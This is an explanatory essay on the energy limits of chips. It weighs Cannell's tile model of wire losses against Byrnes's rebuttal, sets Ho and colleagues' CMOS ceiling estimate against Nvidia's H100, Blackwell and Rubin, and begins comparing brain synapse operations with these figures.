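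Better circuits can also reduce the energy needed to send data between chips. *A 1.17pJ/b 25Gb/s/pin Ground-Referenced Single Ended Serial Link* (Wilson, Turner and colleagues) describes an electrical link that uses 1,170 fJ per bit, near the bottom of the range in the table.

### Cannell's tile model

Cannell's figure of 100 fJ per bit per millimetre comes from a simple model of a wire. He takes its basic idea from Cavin, Zhirnov and their colleagues, who described computers as arrangements of the smallest possible devices, or tiles. He then reasons as follows:

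1. A wire is a row of tiles. Each tile holds one bit and copies it to the next.
2. The length of a tile is the de Broglie wavelength of an electron, roughly the distance over which quantum mechanics spreads out its position. This is about 1.2 nanometres for an electron with an energy of 1 eV.
3. Each copy overwrites whatever the next tile held before, so the wire has to dissipate a bit's worth of energy at every tile.
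4. That energy is about 1 eV for a reliable signal. It could be as low as 0.1 eV if the wire can tolerate frequent errors.

A millimetre contains roughly a million tiles. At 1 eV each, they dissipate about 160 fJ, which Cannell rounds to 100 fJ. At 0.1 eV each, he estimates about 10 fJ, but the chip would need complicated error-correction circuits.

These figures closely match measurements of real wires. For example, Cannell cites a low-voltage link, built in a 45-nanometre process, that uses 40.4 fJ per bit per millimetre. He concludes that wires are already near their limit and that further progress in chipmaking will improve them only slightly.

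The model lowers Cannell's estimate of headroom by about an order of magnitude. He first calculates that a 2021 GPU uses about 100 watts, while one with the smallest possible transistors would need only 1 watt, leaving two orders of magnitude of improvement. But he thinks each transistor also needs perhaps ten tiles of wire, which raises the minimum to around 10 watts and leaves only one order of magnitude.

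### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who trained as a physicist, rejects the tile model in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). He argues that thermodynamics sets no minimum on the energy needed to move a bit. For example, the Earth carries all the data stored on it around the Sun every year using almost no energy.

Landauer's limit applies to copying a bit onto a tile with unknown contents, because four possible combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11) become two (00 and 11). Byrnes argues that states don't merge like this along a wire. He considers a wire 100 micrometres long whose voltage rises over a tenth of a nanosecond. A signal moving at half the speed of light crosses the wire in less than a hundredth of that time, so the voltage rises almost equally everywhere. Neighbouring tiles of the wire therefore never hold different bits, so there are no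 such states to merge.

Byrnes also objects to the use of the electron's wavelength. A wire's resistance, capacitance and inductance per unit length determine how it carries a signal, and the behaviour of individual electrons matters only through its effect on these quantities.

He explains the high energy use of real wires by a mismatch between two voltages:

- **The transistor needs about 500 millivolts.** At room temperature, even an ideal transistor needs a change of about 60 millivolts on its gate to change the current tenfold. One estimate that Ho and colleagues cite allows 200 millivolts to keep leakage low and another 300 to let enough current through.
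- **The wire needs about 0.7 millivolts.** A signal on a wire only has to stand out from the electrical noise that heat produces. For a wire with impedance Z and a signal with bandwidth f, this noise is about √(kTZf). With an impedance of 100 ohms and a bandwidth of 3 gigahertz, it comes to 0.035 millivolts. A signal 20 times as strong is very unlikely to be misread.

Chips use the same voltage for transistors and wires, so the wires run at about 700 times the voltage they need. Energy rises with the square of voltage, so the wires use about 500,000 times the energy they need, which Byrnes rounds to six orders of magnitude.

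The saving would be much smaller on short wires. Byrnes treats a wire as a transmission line, along which signals travel as waves, but most wires on a chip are so short that they act as capacitors. Heat produces a random voltage of √(kT/C) on a capacitor, where C is its capacitance. Shorter wires have less capacitance, so they are noisier. If the signal is again 20 times stronger than the noise, the energy ½CV² is 200 kT, or about 5 eV, whatever the length of the wire. Replacing a 500-millivolt signal with this one would reduce the energy by a factor of about 30,000 on a 1-millimetre wire, about 300 on a 10-micrometre wire, and about 7 on a 240-nanometre wire, which is roughly the length of wire per transistor that Ho and colleagues estimate for an H100.

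Byrnes is therefore right that wires could use far less energy, but a whole chip could not cut its energy use by a factor of a million. The saving would depend on how much of the chip's energy goes into long wires. Byrnes allows in a footnote that sending a bit reliably might always take around 20 kT, regardless of distance.

### Why both models fit present chips

Cannell regards the match between his model and real wires as strong evidence for the model. Byrnes calls the match a coincidence and shows that the ordinary capacitor formula gives similar values. To allow for future improvements, Byrnes uses a lower capacitance than that of present wires, which gives about 11 fJ per bit per millimetre at 500 millivolts.

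The table compares the two models at different voltages. The middle column gives the heat from one change of voltage, using the present capacitance of 2 picofarads per centimetre. The last column scales Cannell's rounded figure of 100 fJ in proportion to the energy per tile, keeping the tiles at about 1 nanometre.

| Voltage | Capacitor formula, per mm | Tile model, per mm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 V | 100 fJ | 100 fJ |
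| 0.5 V | 25 fJ | 50 fJ |
| 0.1 V | 1 fJ | 10 fJ |
| 0.7 mV | 0.00005 fJ | below the model's minimum |

The models agree at 1 volt and differ by only a factor of two at 0.5 volts. Nearly all chips work in or near this range, so measurements of ordinary chips cannot show which model is right. Wires at lower voltages provide a better test.

*A 6.5-to-23.3fJ/b/mm Balanced Charge-Recycling Bus* (2016) describes such a link, built by Nvidia engineers. They stacked two sets of wires between the power supply and ground, so that each set used only half the supply voltage. The energy fell with the square of the voltage, as the capacitor formula predicts. If the supply was about 0.7 volts, each wire changed by 0.35 volts. The formula then gives 12 fJ per millimetre for each change, or 6 fJ per bit for random data, while the tile model gives about 35 fJ. The measured range of 6.5 to 23.3 fJ fits the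 capacitor formula better. Its lower end is also below the 10 fJ that Cannell thought would require complex error correction.

Conventional wires can improve only so far. Lowering the supply from 0.7 to 0.5 volts would halve their energy use. Some studies that Ho and colleagues cite put the most efficient voltage for certain circuits near 0.2 volts. Lowering the supply that far would cut the wires' energy use by a factor of 12, but the circuits would run much more slowly. Better insulation could reduce energy use by at most another factor of four. Together, these changes would make a millimetre of wire between 8 and 50 times more efficient. Cannell's conclusion that wires have little room to improve is therefore too pessimistic by about a factor of ten, even for chips that use ordinary transistors. Designers can also shorten the wires by making transistors smaller or placing memory closer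 to the processor, and the tile model does not rule out either.

### The prize contest

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel offered a *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. The essay had impressed him, and he was puzzled that so few people had discussed it, but he could not judge the physics himself. He promised to reward entries that engaged closely with Cannell's technical claims and moved the debate forward, whether or not they were right.

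The contest drew more than 100 comments. In July, Gietelink Oldenziel announced four winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). They were Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, a commenter called spxtr, and Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the estimate of the CMOS ceiling with Ho and Besiroglu. Each received $150, and Cannell contributed part of the money.

Erdil suggested testing the tile model on a long cable, and spxtr worked out an example. If 1 watt of signal power at 5 gigahertz enters 100 metres of commercial coaxial cable, about 0.09 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the maximum data rate for a given signal and noise, puts the limit at about 160 billion bits per second. At that rate, the heat is about 0.05 fJ per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than Cannell's lower figure.

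Cannell replied that he had been discussing dense wiring on chips, and that real cable equipment uses about 1 to 5 fJ per bit per millimetre. Those figures are below his 10 fJ even though they include energy used by the electronics at the ends. Coaxial cable therefore disproves a universal minimum for metal wires, but it is far too thick to connect transistors, so it doesn't show that chipmakers could build much better wires. spxtr attributes the 10 to 100 fJ used by wires on chips to engineering constraints.

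Gietelink Oldenziel was at first very sympathetic to Cannell's position and had given a talk on it. He later became much more sceptical and called the tile model "likely invalid". He described himself as a layman and had not set out to decide who was right, so his change of mind is weaker evidence than the calculations. He still thought many of Cannell's points about trade-offs in brain and computer design were sensible.

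In a later comment, Cannell wrote that he regretted using the word "fundamental" in the original essay. He had meant a trade-off between energy and space for wires that dissipate their signals, and the essay had already named optical and superconducting links as exceptions. Larger structures can carry a bit with less energy per millimetre, but fewer fit on a chip. He suggested a hypothetical carbon-nanotube wire might reach about 0.1 fJ per bit per millimetre, though its signals would be much slower.

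That would be a thousand times better than the 100 fJ Cannell had presented as close to the limit. He still thinks the trade-off is hard, because the brain's nerve fibres and the wires on chips use similar amounts of energy despite their separate origins. His revised claim is more plausible, but it depends on which materials and designs engineers can make work.

### Switches that work at lower voltages

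To save most of the energy used in long wires, chipmakers would need either a device that raises a wire's tiny voltage before it reaches the transistor, or a switch that responds to that voltage. Byrnes takes this approach from Eli Yablonovitch, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Yablonovitch directs a centre for energy-efficient electronics that received $50 million from the US National Science Foundation over ten years.

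A voltage converter would sit in front of each transistor and multiply the voltage by around 500. In one design, a voltage makes a block of piezoelectric material change shape and press on a second block, which produces a higher voltage. Another design uses ferroelectric materials, whose internal electric charges can shift in a way that amplifies a voltage under certain conditions. Both designs conserve energy, because the higher voltage comes with less charge. The wire must still supply the energy that the transistor's gate needs, so a converter saves energy only in the wire.

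A mechanical switch opens and closes a connection by moving a tiny arm. A voltage gives an object energy in proportion to its electric charge, so an electron needs 500 millivolts to gain 0.5 eV, but an arm carrying the charge of 1,000 electrons needs only 0.5 millivolts. Even at this lower voltage, heat is therefore no more likely to move the arm by accident than to push an electron over the barrier in an ordinary transistor.

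Tunnel transistors use a quantum effect that lets electrons pass through a barrier rather than over it. Voltage controls how easily they pass through, and in theory the current can be turned on or off with a smaller change in voltage than in a conventional transistor. A fifth approach uses a current to flip a small magnet, which changes the resistance of a connection.

Byrnes assessed all five in 2023:

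| Device | State of development in 2023 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Piezoelectric converter | An IBM group had published a design and apparently dropped the project | Unclear, but probably practical difficulties |
| Ferroelectric converter | Research was continuing | Works only under certain conditions |
| Mechanical switch | Sound in principle | Reliability, speed and parts that stick together |
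| Tunnel transistor | Probably sound in theory | No proven route to mass production |
| Magnetic switch | Worked, and switched quickly | Too little difference between on and off |

Some of these approaches had worked in laboratory demonstrations, but none was ready for mass production. A chipmaker would have to put billions of the devices on each chip without raising its cost much or making too many chips faulty. Byrnes was confident that at least some of the approaches faced no physical barrier, but he did not expect them in commercial chips soon.

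### Superconducting and optical links

Superconducting wires have no electrical resistance, so they can carry a signal without turning its energy into heat. The experimental circuits that Markov describes work at about 4 kelvins. Even an ideal refrigerator needs about 74 joules to move 1 joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, so a superconducting link saves energy only if it cuts losses by more than that factor. Cannell considers superconducting wires impractical for the foreseeable future.

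Optical links send data as light and use most of their energy converting electrical signals to light and back, so the energy per bit hardly depends on distance. TeraPHY, which Cannell considered the best link available when he wrote his essay in 2022, used about 5,000 fJ per bit. A wire that uses 100 fJ per bit per millimetre uses that much over 5 centimetres, so TeraPHY saves energy only over longer distances. Nvidia's charge-recycling wires would have to be more than 20 centimetres long before TeraPHY used less energy.

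Light is also hard to fit between transistors. A photon with an energy of 1 eV has a wavelength of about 1,240 nanometres, a thousand times that of an electron with the same energy, so the parts that guide light are far larger than the wires they would replace. Byrnes agrees with Cannell on this point, and in 2023 he knew of no plan for optical links that could replace more than 90 percent of the wire length on a chip. Optical links are better suited to carrying data between chips and across data centres, where the distances are long enough to justify converting signals between electrical and optical form.

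## How far current chips are from the CMOS ceiling

The CMOS ceiling is the highest efficiency that conventional chips could reach in practice. Ho and colleagues estimated it by calculating the least energy that a chip's transistors and wires could use for one FLOP. Their central estimate is about 200 times the efficiency of Nvidia's H100, with a wide margin of error. Cannell estimates that GPUs can still improve by a factor of between 3 and 100. Part of the gap between the two estimates comes from different assumptions about how many of a chip's transistors switch in each clock cycle.

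### How the estimate works

The model adds the energy of the transistors to the energy of the wires:

**energy per FLOP = Q × N + C × L × N × V²**

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch per FLOP. Each switch also charges one wire, of average length L and capacitance C per metre, to voltage V. Efficiency is 1 divided by the total energy per FLOP. Ho and colleagues apply the formula to 4-bit (FP4) operations, which need the least energy, to get an upper limit on efficiency.

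Ho and colleagues estimated the minimum energy per switch by starting with the Landauer limit and raising it by one to two orders of magnitude to make the bit reliable. Earlier studies had put the minimum for conventional switches between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. Ho and colleagues raised the upper end to 10⁻¹⁸ joules, which gives a range of about 0.2 to 6 eV.

The estimate of the smallest plausible number of switches per FLOP starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit whole numbers. This circuit needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors in total. The estimate lowers this to 300 because a circuit designed as a whole often needs fewer parts. Only about a tenth of the transistors in a practical chip switch in any one cycle, so the minimum is 30 switches per FLOP.

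Real chips also need transistors to control the arithmetic. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it performs in a cycle. Even if only a third of them serve FP16 arithmetic, that third is about ten times the 4,800 transistors that a simple 16-bit multiplier would need. Ho and colleagues therefore set the maximum at 3,000 switches per FP4 operation, which allows for ten times as many transistors as a simple 4-bit multiplier and assumes that all of them switch.

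The estimate of wire length comes from the H100's power. If charging wires at 1 volt used all of the chip's 700 watts, and a tenth of the transistors switched in each cycle, each transistor would have about 240 nanometres of wire. That is five times the 48-nanometre spacing between gates in the most advanced manufacturing processes, and the model keeps this ratio fixed as transistors shrink. The 2022 industry roadmap projects that the spacing will fall only to 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. Estimates of the smallest possible transistor allow a spacing of about 2.5 nanometres, which gives 12.5 nanometres of wire.

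The inference is rough. At 0.7 volts, a more typical supply voltage, the same calculation gives about 490 nanometres of wire. But some of the 700 watts goes to transistors and memory rather than wire, which lowers the estimate, so the two errors partly cancel.

Ho and colleagues use a range for capacitance from a tenth of its present value up to its present value. Their range for voltage is from 0.1 volts up to 0.6 volts, which is the roadmap's projection. Transistors can in theory work at 36 millivolts, but an ideal transistor at that voltage passes only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved.

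The model leaves out leakage. With an older type of transistor, leakage in a chip the size of the H100 would use about 520 watts. FinFETs, in which the gate wraps around a raised fin of silicon, cut this to about 0.01 watts in the calculation, so ignoring leakage is reasonable at ordinary voltages. At 0.1 volts, though, even an ideal transistor passes only about 46 times as much current when on as when off, so leakage could matter in the most optimistic cases. Ho and colleagues list leakage among the points later work should improve.

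### From ranges to a central estimate

Ho and colleagues combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value for each parameter and calculates the resulting efficiency. Each factor of ten within a range is equally likely to be picked. Because the parameters might depend on one another in unknown ways, the simulation also makes them rise and fall together to varying degrees, which widens the spread of results.

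The last column of the table shows how much the ceiling changes when one parameter moves across its whole range and the others stay in the middle of theirs, measured on a logarithmic scale.

| Parameter | Range | Change in the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per FLOP | 30 to 3,000 | 100-fold |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | 6-fold |
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J | 5.5-fold |
| Wire length per switch | 12.5 to 190 nm | 4-fold |
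| Wire capacitance | 0.2 to 2 pF/cm | 3-fold |

The number of switches matters most because it multiplies the energy of both transistors and wires. It depends on chip design rather than transistor physics, so understanding the physics better would still leave much of the uncertainty.

The simulation gives a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4/J, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five. To convert this to FP16, Ho and colleagues divide by 16, because the number of gates in a simple multiplier grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16/J, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹² FP16/J. They conclude that efficiency has a 50 percent chance of levelling off before it improves about 200-fold. They also give a range of 50-fold to 1,000-fold for the remaining improvement, which is roughly one standard deviation either side of the central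 estimate.

In their example, a training run that used as much energy in a year as the whole world did in 2021 could perform about 10³⁵ FP16 operations on chips at the CMOS ceiling. That is around 10 billion times the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

The paper says that wires alone would allow between 1.5 × 10¹³ and 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/J, but putting the stated inputs into the formula gives 2.4 × 10¹³ to 1.3 × 10¹⁹. The published bounds match a calculation that uses V where the formula has V².

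The slip does not seem to affect the main result. With V in place of V², mid-range parameters would give a ceiling of 3.6 × 10¹⁵ FP4/J. Varying the parameters across their ranges can only bring the average below that, because the larger of the two energies dominates the sum. The published average is higher, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵, so the simulation almost certainly squared the voltage. With V², mid-range parameters give 9.3 × 10¹⁵, and varying them reduces this by about half.

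### What the model leaves out

The ceiling applies to digital chips that store information as electric charge, lose their signal energy at each switch, and keep memory separate from logic. FinFETs count as conventional CMOS, but these technologies do not:

- reversible circuits
- analog circuits, which compute with continuous quantities instead of bits
- optical links and devices that store bits in the spin of electrons
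- in-memory computing, which does arithmetic where the data are stored
- engineered nanomaterials, such as wires made of carbon nanotubes

A chip that used any of these could exceed the ceiling without contradicting the estimate.

Even for conventional chips, the model is optimistic about memory because it treats the short wires inside an arithmetic unit as typical and leaves out the longer ones to main memory. An FP4 operation at the ceiling would use about 0.2 fJ, while reading one 4-bit number from today's main memory uses about 20,000 fJ, the energy of about 94,000 such operations. Unless memory also improved, a chip near the ceiling would have to use each number it fetched tens of thousands of times to keep memory reads from dominating its energy use.

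Some of the model's lowest energies are also too low to be practical. A switch that uses 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules has a bit energy of about 0.19 eV, and heat would flip it about once in every 1,400 switches. A large chip needs roughly 1.5 eV per bit to avoid frequent errors, and almost 60 percent of the model's range for switching energy, measured on a logarithmic scale, lies below that. Raising the minimum to 1.5 eV would nearly halve the ceiling, to a little over 100 times the H100's efficiency. The model's best case for wires is impossible because it gives each wire 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than the Landauer limit, so noise would overwhelm the signal. The ceiling is therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the machines the model covers.

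### Where Blackwell and Rubin stand

Nvidia has released two generations of AI chips since the H100, Blackwell and Rubin. It lists the performance of a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin GPUs as 160 × 10¹⁸ operations per second in FP16 and 1,400 × 10¹⁸ in FP4 for training. Each GPU therefore performs 4 × 10¹⁵ FP16 or 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second, and its share of the site's power is 2,500 watts. For inference (running a trained model), Nvidia lists a higher FP4 figure, equivalent to 50 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU.

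The site's power goes to more than the GPUs. AgentWiki's *Nvidia Vera Rubin*, an unofficial source, gives 1,800 to 2,300 watts per GPU, so estimates of the chip's own efficiency are tentative.

The Blackwell figures come from comparisons with Rubin. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, Rubin performs 35 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per second, 3.5 times as many as the GB200 version of Blackwell, which puts Blackwell at 10 × 10¹⁵. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis reports that FP16 performance rose only about 1.6-fold from Blackwell to Rubin, which puts Blackwell at 2.5 × 10¹⁵. For power, the table uses Epoch AI's round figure of 1,000 watts for a current AI chip.

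| Chip | Power per GPU | FP16/J | FP16 headroom | FP4/J | FP4 headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 × 10¹² | 207 | none listed | none listed |
| Blackwell | about 1,000 W | 2.5 × 10¹² | 120 | 1.0 × 10¹³ | 470 |
| Rubin, chip only | 1,800 to 2,300 W | 1.7 to 2.2 × 10¹² | 130 to 170 | 1.5 to 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 to 310 |
| Rubin, whole site | 2,500 W | 1.6 × 10¹² | 180 | 1.4 × 10¹³ | 340 |

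Headroom here means the central estimate of the ceiling divided by a chip's peak efficiency. Rubin appears to be no more efficient than Blackwell at FP16, and may be slightly less efficient, but at FP4 it is 1.5 to 1.9 times as efficient.

The same chip has two to four times as much headroom at FP4 as at FP16. The model assumes that halving the number of bits cuts the energy of an operation to a quarter, so its FP4 ceiling is 16 times its FP16 ceiling. Blackwell's FLOP/J only doubles with each halving. Halving the bits cuts the number of gates in a multiplier to about a quarter, but it only halves the energy needed to move the numbers and hardly changes the control circuits. If the ceiling also only doubled with each halving, and the FP4 ceiling stayed the same, the FP16 ceiling would be 1.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J and the H100 would have about 830-fold headroom instead of 207-fold.

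Rubin's performance rises 4.4-fold from FP16 to FP8 and twofold from FP8 to FP4. The first increase is close to the model's assumption, but it doesn't show that circuits naturally improve at that rate as precision falls. SemiAnalysis attributes the pattern to Nvidia's emphasis on FP8 and FP4, and a manufacturer can widen the gap between FP16 and FP8 by devoting less of the chip to FP16.

All these figures are peaks, reached only when every arithmetic unit stays busy. Real programs often wait for data from memory or other chips. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a technical blog post about Nvidia's Rubin server rack, predicts that the rack will run most programs 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the preceding Blackwell rack. Nvidia claims 3.5 times for training and 5 times for inference, though only for FP4 programs optimised with its own software. Rubin also uses more power, so energy efficiency on ordinary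 programs would improve less than speed.

The CMOS ceiling is also a peak figure, so comparing it with the peak efficiency of current chips is fair. The efficiency chips achieve in practice is further below the ceiling, but better transistors alone would not close that extra gap. Engineers would also have to supply data faster and keep the chip busy.

### Why Cannell's estimates are lower

Cannell has since given an even lower figure than the one to two OOM in *Brain Efficiency*, based on work by Ralph Cavin and others. An earlier paper by Zhirnov, Cavin and colleagues, *Limits to Binary Logic Switch Scaling*, derived limits for conventional computers from the least energy a computation needs. Cannell takes 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules as the least energy a switch and its local wires will use when CMOS stops improving. He divides the 450 watts of Nvidia's RTX 4090 by the number of transistor switches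 per second, assuming that half of the transistors switch in each cycle. This gives 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, only about 2.7 times the minimum.

Applying the same method to the H100 shows how his estimate relates to the CMOS ceiling. Each row of the table changes one more assumption than the row above it.

| Assumption changed | Headroom of the H100 |
|---|---|
| Cannell's method: half of the transistors switch per cycle | 5 |
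| A tenth of the transistors switch per cycle | 24 |
| The minimum per switch is 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ J, the middle of the Ho model's ranges | 130 |
| Better design needs a third as many switches per operation | 410 |
| The parameters vary across their full ranges | 207 |

Phone chips suggest that it is more realistic to assume a tenth of transistors switch in each cycle than half. In an exchange with Cannell, another LessWrong user made the same calculation for the iPhone 14's processor. If half of its transistors switched in each cycle, each switch would use about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, less than a quarter of the supposed minimum. If a tenth switched, each would use about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, just above the minimum. Cannell agreed that many of a chip's circuits are idle at any time. Assuming a tenth instead of half raises the lower figure in *Brain Efficiency* from about 10-fold to 50-fold.

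The minimum energy per switch is harder to settle. The middle of the Ho model's ranges corresponds to about 2.2 eV for a transistor and its wire together, only slightly more than one reliable bit needs, so chips would have to work with signals of a few electrons. Cannell's minimum of about 12 eV leaves more margin for ordinary transistors. The H100 would have about 70-fold headroom under Cannell's minimum, with a tenth of the transistors switching and the more efficient circuit design. That is well above Cannell's own estimate of about threefold, but within the range Ho and colleagues consider likely.

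### The industry roadmap

The 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, a forecast of transistor technology by chipmakers and researchers, is much more pessimistic than the Ho model. If wires shorten in proportion to the gate spacing it forecasts for 2037, and supply voltage falls from about 0.7 to 0.6 volts, each wire will use only about 1.7 times less energy.

Current chips may already be close to the plateau in signal energy that Frank and Edwards cite from the roadmap, which is 1,250 eV, or about 0.2 fJ, per gate. If a tenth of its transistors are switching, the H100 uses about 0.05 fJ per transistor switch, or about 0.2 fJ for a simple gate of four transistors. This comparison is rough because gates differ in size and in how much wire they drive.

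The roadmap's 0.2 fJ (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) is about 100 times Cannell's 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, largely because it describes a working gate that must drive several others through wires. The gap has long been this large. For 22-nanometre chips, engineers expected the smallest transistor to use about 10⁻¹⁸ joules by itself and about 10⁻¹⁶ joules with its connections. Estimates that consider only the transistor therefore show far more room for improvement, unless they also assume the connections will shrink.

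If efficiency kept doubling every 2.7 years, it would rise about 47-fold between 2022 and 2037. The roadmap's changes to wires and voltage would provide less than a twofold gain. Most of the rest would have to come from better chip design, such as simpler control circuits and memory closer to the arithmetic. The roadmap covers technologies the industry thinks it can manufacture by 2037, so it does not rule out greater improvements later.

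### Power density and dark silicon

A chip also has to get rid of its heat, and the H100 already gives off about 86 watts per square centimetre. Dennard scaling once kept power density constant, but transistor density now rises faster than switching energy falls.

Nvidia's recent chips have gained transistors faster than they have cut the power used per transistor. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors* (2026) reports that Rubin has 4.2 times the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nvidia spreads them across two large pieces of silicon. If AgentWiki's power figures are right, Rubin consumes 2.6 to 3.3 times as much power as the H100, so power per transistor fell by only 22 to 39 percent.

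Cannell expects density to increase about 100-fold while switching energy improves less than tenfold. If chips kept running in the same way, each square centimetre would give off more than ten times as much heat. He expects chipmakers to respond with elaborate cooling or with dark silicon, meaning transistors that must stay idle to keep the chip from overheating. The industry also plans to stack transistors in layers, which makes cooling harder because it adds sources of heat without adding surface to cool.

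Dark silicon can make a chip more efficient even though most of it is idle at any given time. A chip can have separate circuits for different tasks and turn on only the ones it needs. A specialised circuit performs an operation with fewer switches than a general-purpose one.

Designers can also run all the transistors more slowly and at a lower voltage. The LessWrong user who checked Cannell's figures pointed out that one AMD graphics card is about 2.5 times as efficient at 1.5 gigahertz as at 2.6, so he doubted that the RTX 4090, which runs at very high clock speeds, could be within a factor of two or three of the minimum. A separate LessWrong article on Moore's Law argued that even if transistors became no more efficient, GPUs could use more of them productively by running each at a lower power. Cannell maintained that energy is already the main constraint on GPU design. Both can be right,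 since a slower chip saves energy but does less work, and its owner needs more chips to do the same work. Power density therefore limits how much one chip can do in a second, but it does not lower the ceiling on operations per joule.

### How earlier forecasts have fared

For more than twenty years, engineers have expected conventional chips to reach their limits. Michael Frank made several forecasts that can now be tested against newer chips. One, in *Approaching the Physical Limits of Computing* (2005), put the maximum for "today's technology" at around 10 billion operations per joule (10 GFLOP/s per watt) in FP64, the 64-bit format used for scientific computing. Ho and colleagues cite it as an example of a limit that is hard to check because it came without a margin of error.

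Frank began with the signals in the most advanced chips of the time, which contained about 10,000 electrons and carried roughly 1 fJ. He assumed that an FP64 operation takes about 100,000 logic operations, which comes to 10⁻¹⁰ joules per FP64 operation, or 10 billion operations per joule. Rubin can do better. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* lists 33 × 10¹² FP64 operations per second for one GPU, or 200 × 10¹² when it multiplies matrices. With AgentWiki's power figures, that is 14 to 18 billion operations per joule in general and 87 to 111 billion for matrices.

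This doesn't disprove the forecast, because the figure described chips built with 2005 technology. Frank expected field-effect transistors, the kind in CMOS chips, to improve about 100-fold before using fewer electrons made them unreliable. That puts their limit at about 1,000 billion FP64 operations per joule, and Rubin is 9 to 70 times below it. He allowed for another 100-fold improvement from devices that use a single electron per bit.

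Ho and colleagues' central estimate, converted to FP64, is about 18 trillion operations per joule, which is 18 times Frank's limit for field-effect transistors. Both estimates assume a similar number of switches per operation. They differ mainly because Frank thought a transistor would need about 100 electrons, while the middle of the ranges in Ho and colleagues' model implies only a few.

Frank's dates for the CMOS limit were wrong. He expected field-effect transistors to reach their limit by about 2015 if progress continued at its historical rate. *Reversible Computing* (Frank 2004) suggested that conventional CMOS might have only about one order of magnitude left. In January 2005, *The Future of Computing* (Frank 2005) put a leakage limit at about 5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch, only ten times below the chips of the day, and estimated that chips would reach it in four to eight years. *The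 Reversible Computing Question* (Frank 2006) used the same limit, expressed as 2 × 10¹⁷ logic operations per joule. Chips have kept improving well past 2013, partly because switching energy fell more slowly than Frank expected and partly because designers found other ways to raise efficiency.

Much of that progress comes from lower-precision number formats. In the 2004 talk, Frank calculated that a machine performing 10²¹ operations per second would need at least 10 gigawatts, about as much electricity as Norway used. Nvidia's 100-megawatt Rubin site exceeds that speed with a hundredth of the power, but only in FP4. In FP64, its 40,000 GPUs could reach at most 8 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, so reaching 10²¹ would still take about 12.5 gigawatts.

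When Nvidia's A100 was the leading AI chip, Cannell discussed the Moore's Law article with its author and gave a 65 percent chance that operations per joule would improve about tenfold by 2028, and a 10 percent chance that they would improve 100-fold. He later expected about twofold from better manufacturing and fivefold from arithmetic units for low-precision numbers. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100. Switching from FP16 to FP4 on Blackwell adds another factor of four, for a total of about 12. Programs that can use FP4 have therefore already gained the tenfold improvement, while those that still need FP16 have gained only about threefold.

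## How close the brain comes to the same limits

Researchers compare the brain with chips by dividing the number of operations it performs per second by its power in watts. They know the power to within a factor of about two, but their estimates of the operations span a factor of at least 10,000. How close the brain appears to its limit depends even more on which limit is used. The brain uses hundreds of thousands of times more energy than thermodynamics requires, but Cannell puts it within about a factor of ten of the best conventional machine.

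### Counting operations at synapses

The brain contains about 100 billion neurons. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre called an axon. The axon's branches end at synapses, junctions where the spike releases chemicals called neurotransmitters. The neurotransmitters open channels in the next neuron, and ions (charged atoms) flow through these channels, raising or lowering the neuron's voltage. If the voltage passes a threshold, that neuron fires too. Each synapse has a weight, which determines how much a spike changes the voltage, and the brain learns partly by adjusting these weights.

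Artificial neural networks imitate this by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Most estimates of the brain's computation therefore count events at synapses:

**operations per second = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × operations per spike**

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) uses this formula for the estimate Carlsmith takes most seriously. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts.

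| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. Carlsmith gives most weight to calculations like Peter Lennie's. Lennie estimated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, fire 0.16 times per second on average. He got only 0.94 even when he chose values that all understated the energy a spike uses. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Many older estimates of brain computation assumed about 100 spikes per second. Direct recordings can also overstate the rate, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells.

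At the low end, a spike takes one FLOP because its main effect is to add the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage. A spike either happens or doesn't, so no multiplication is needed. Most estimates put the information in a synapse's weight at around 5 bits or fewer, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be precise enough.

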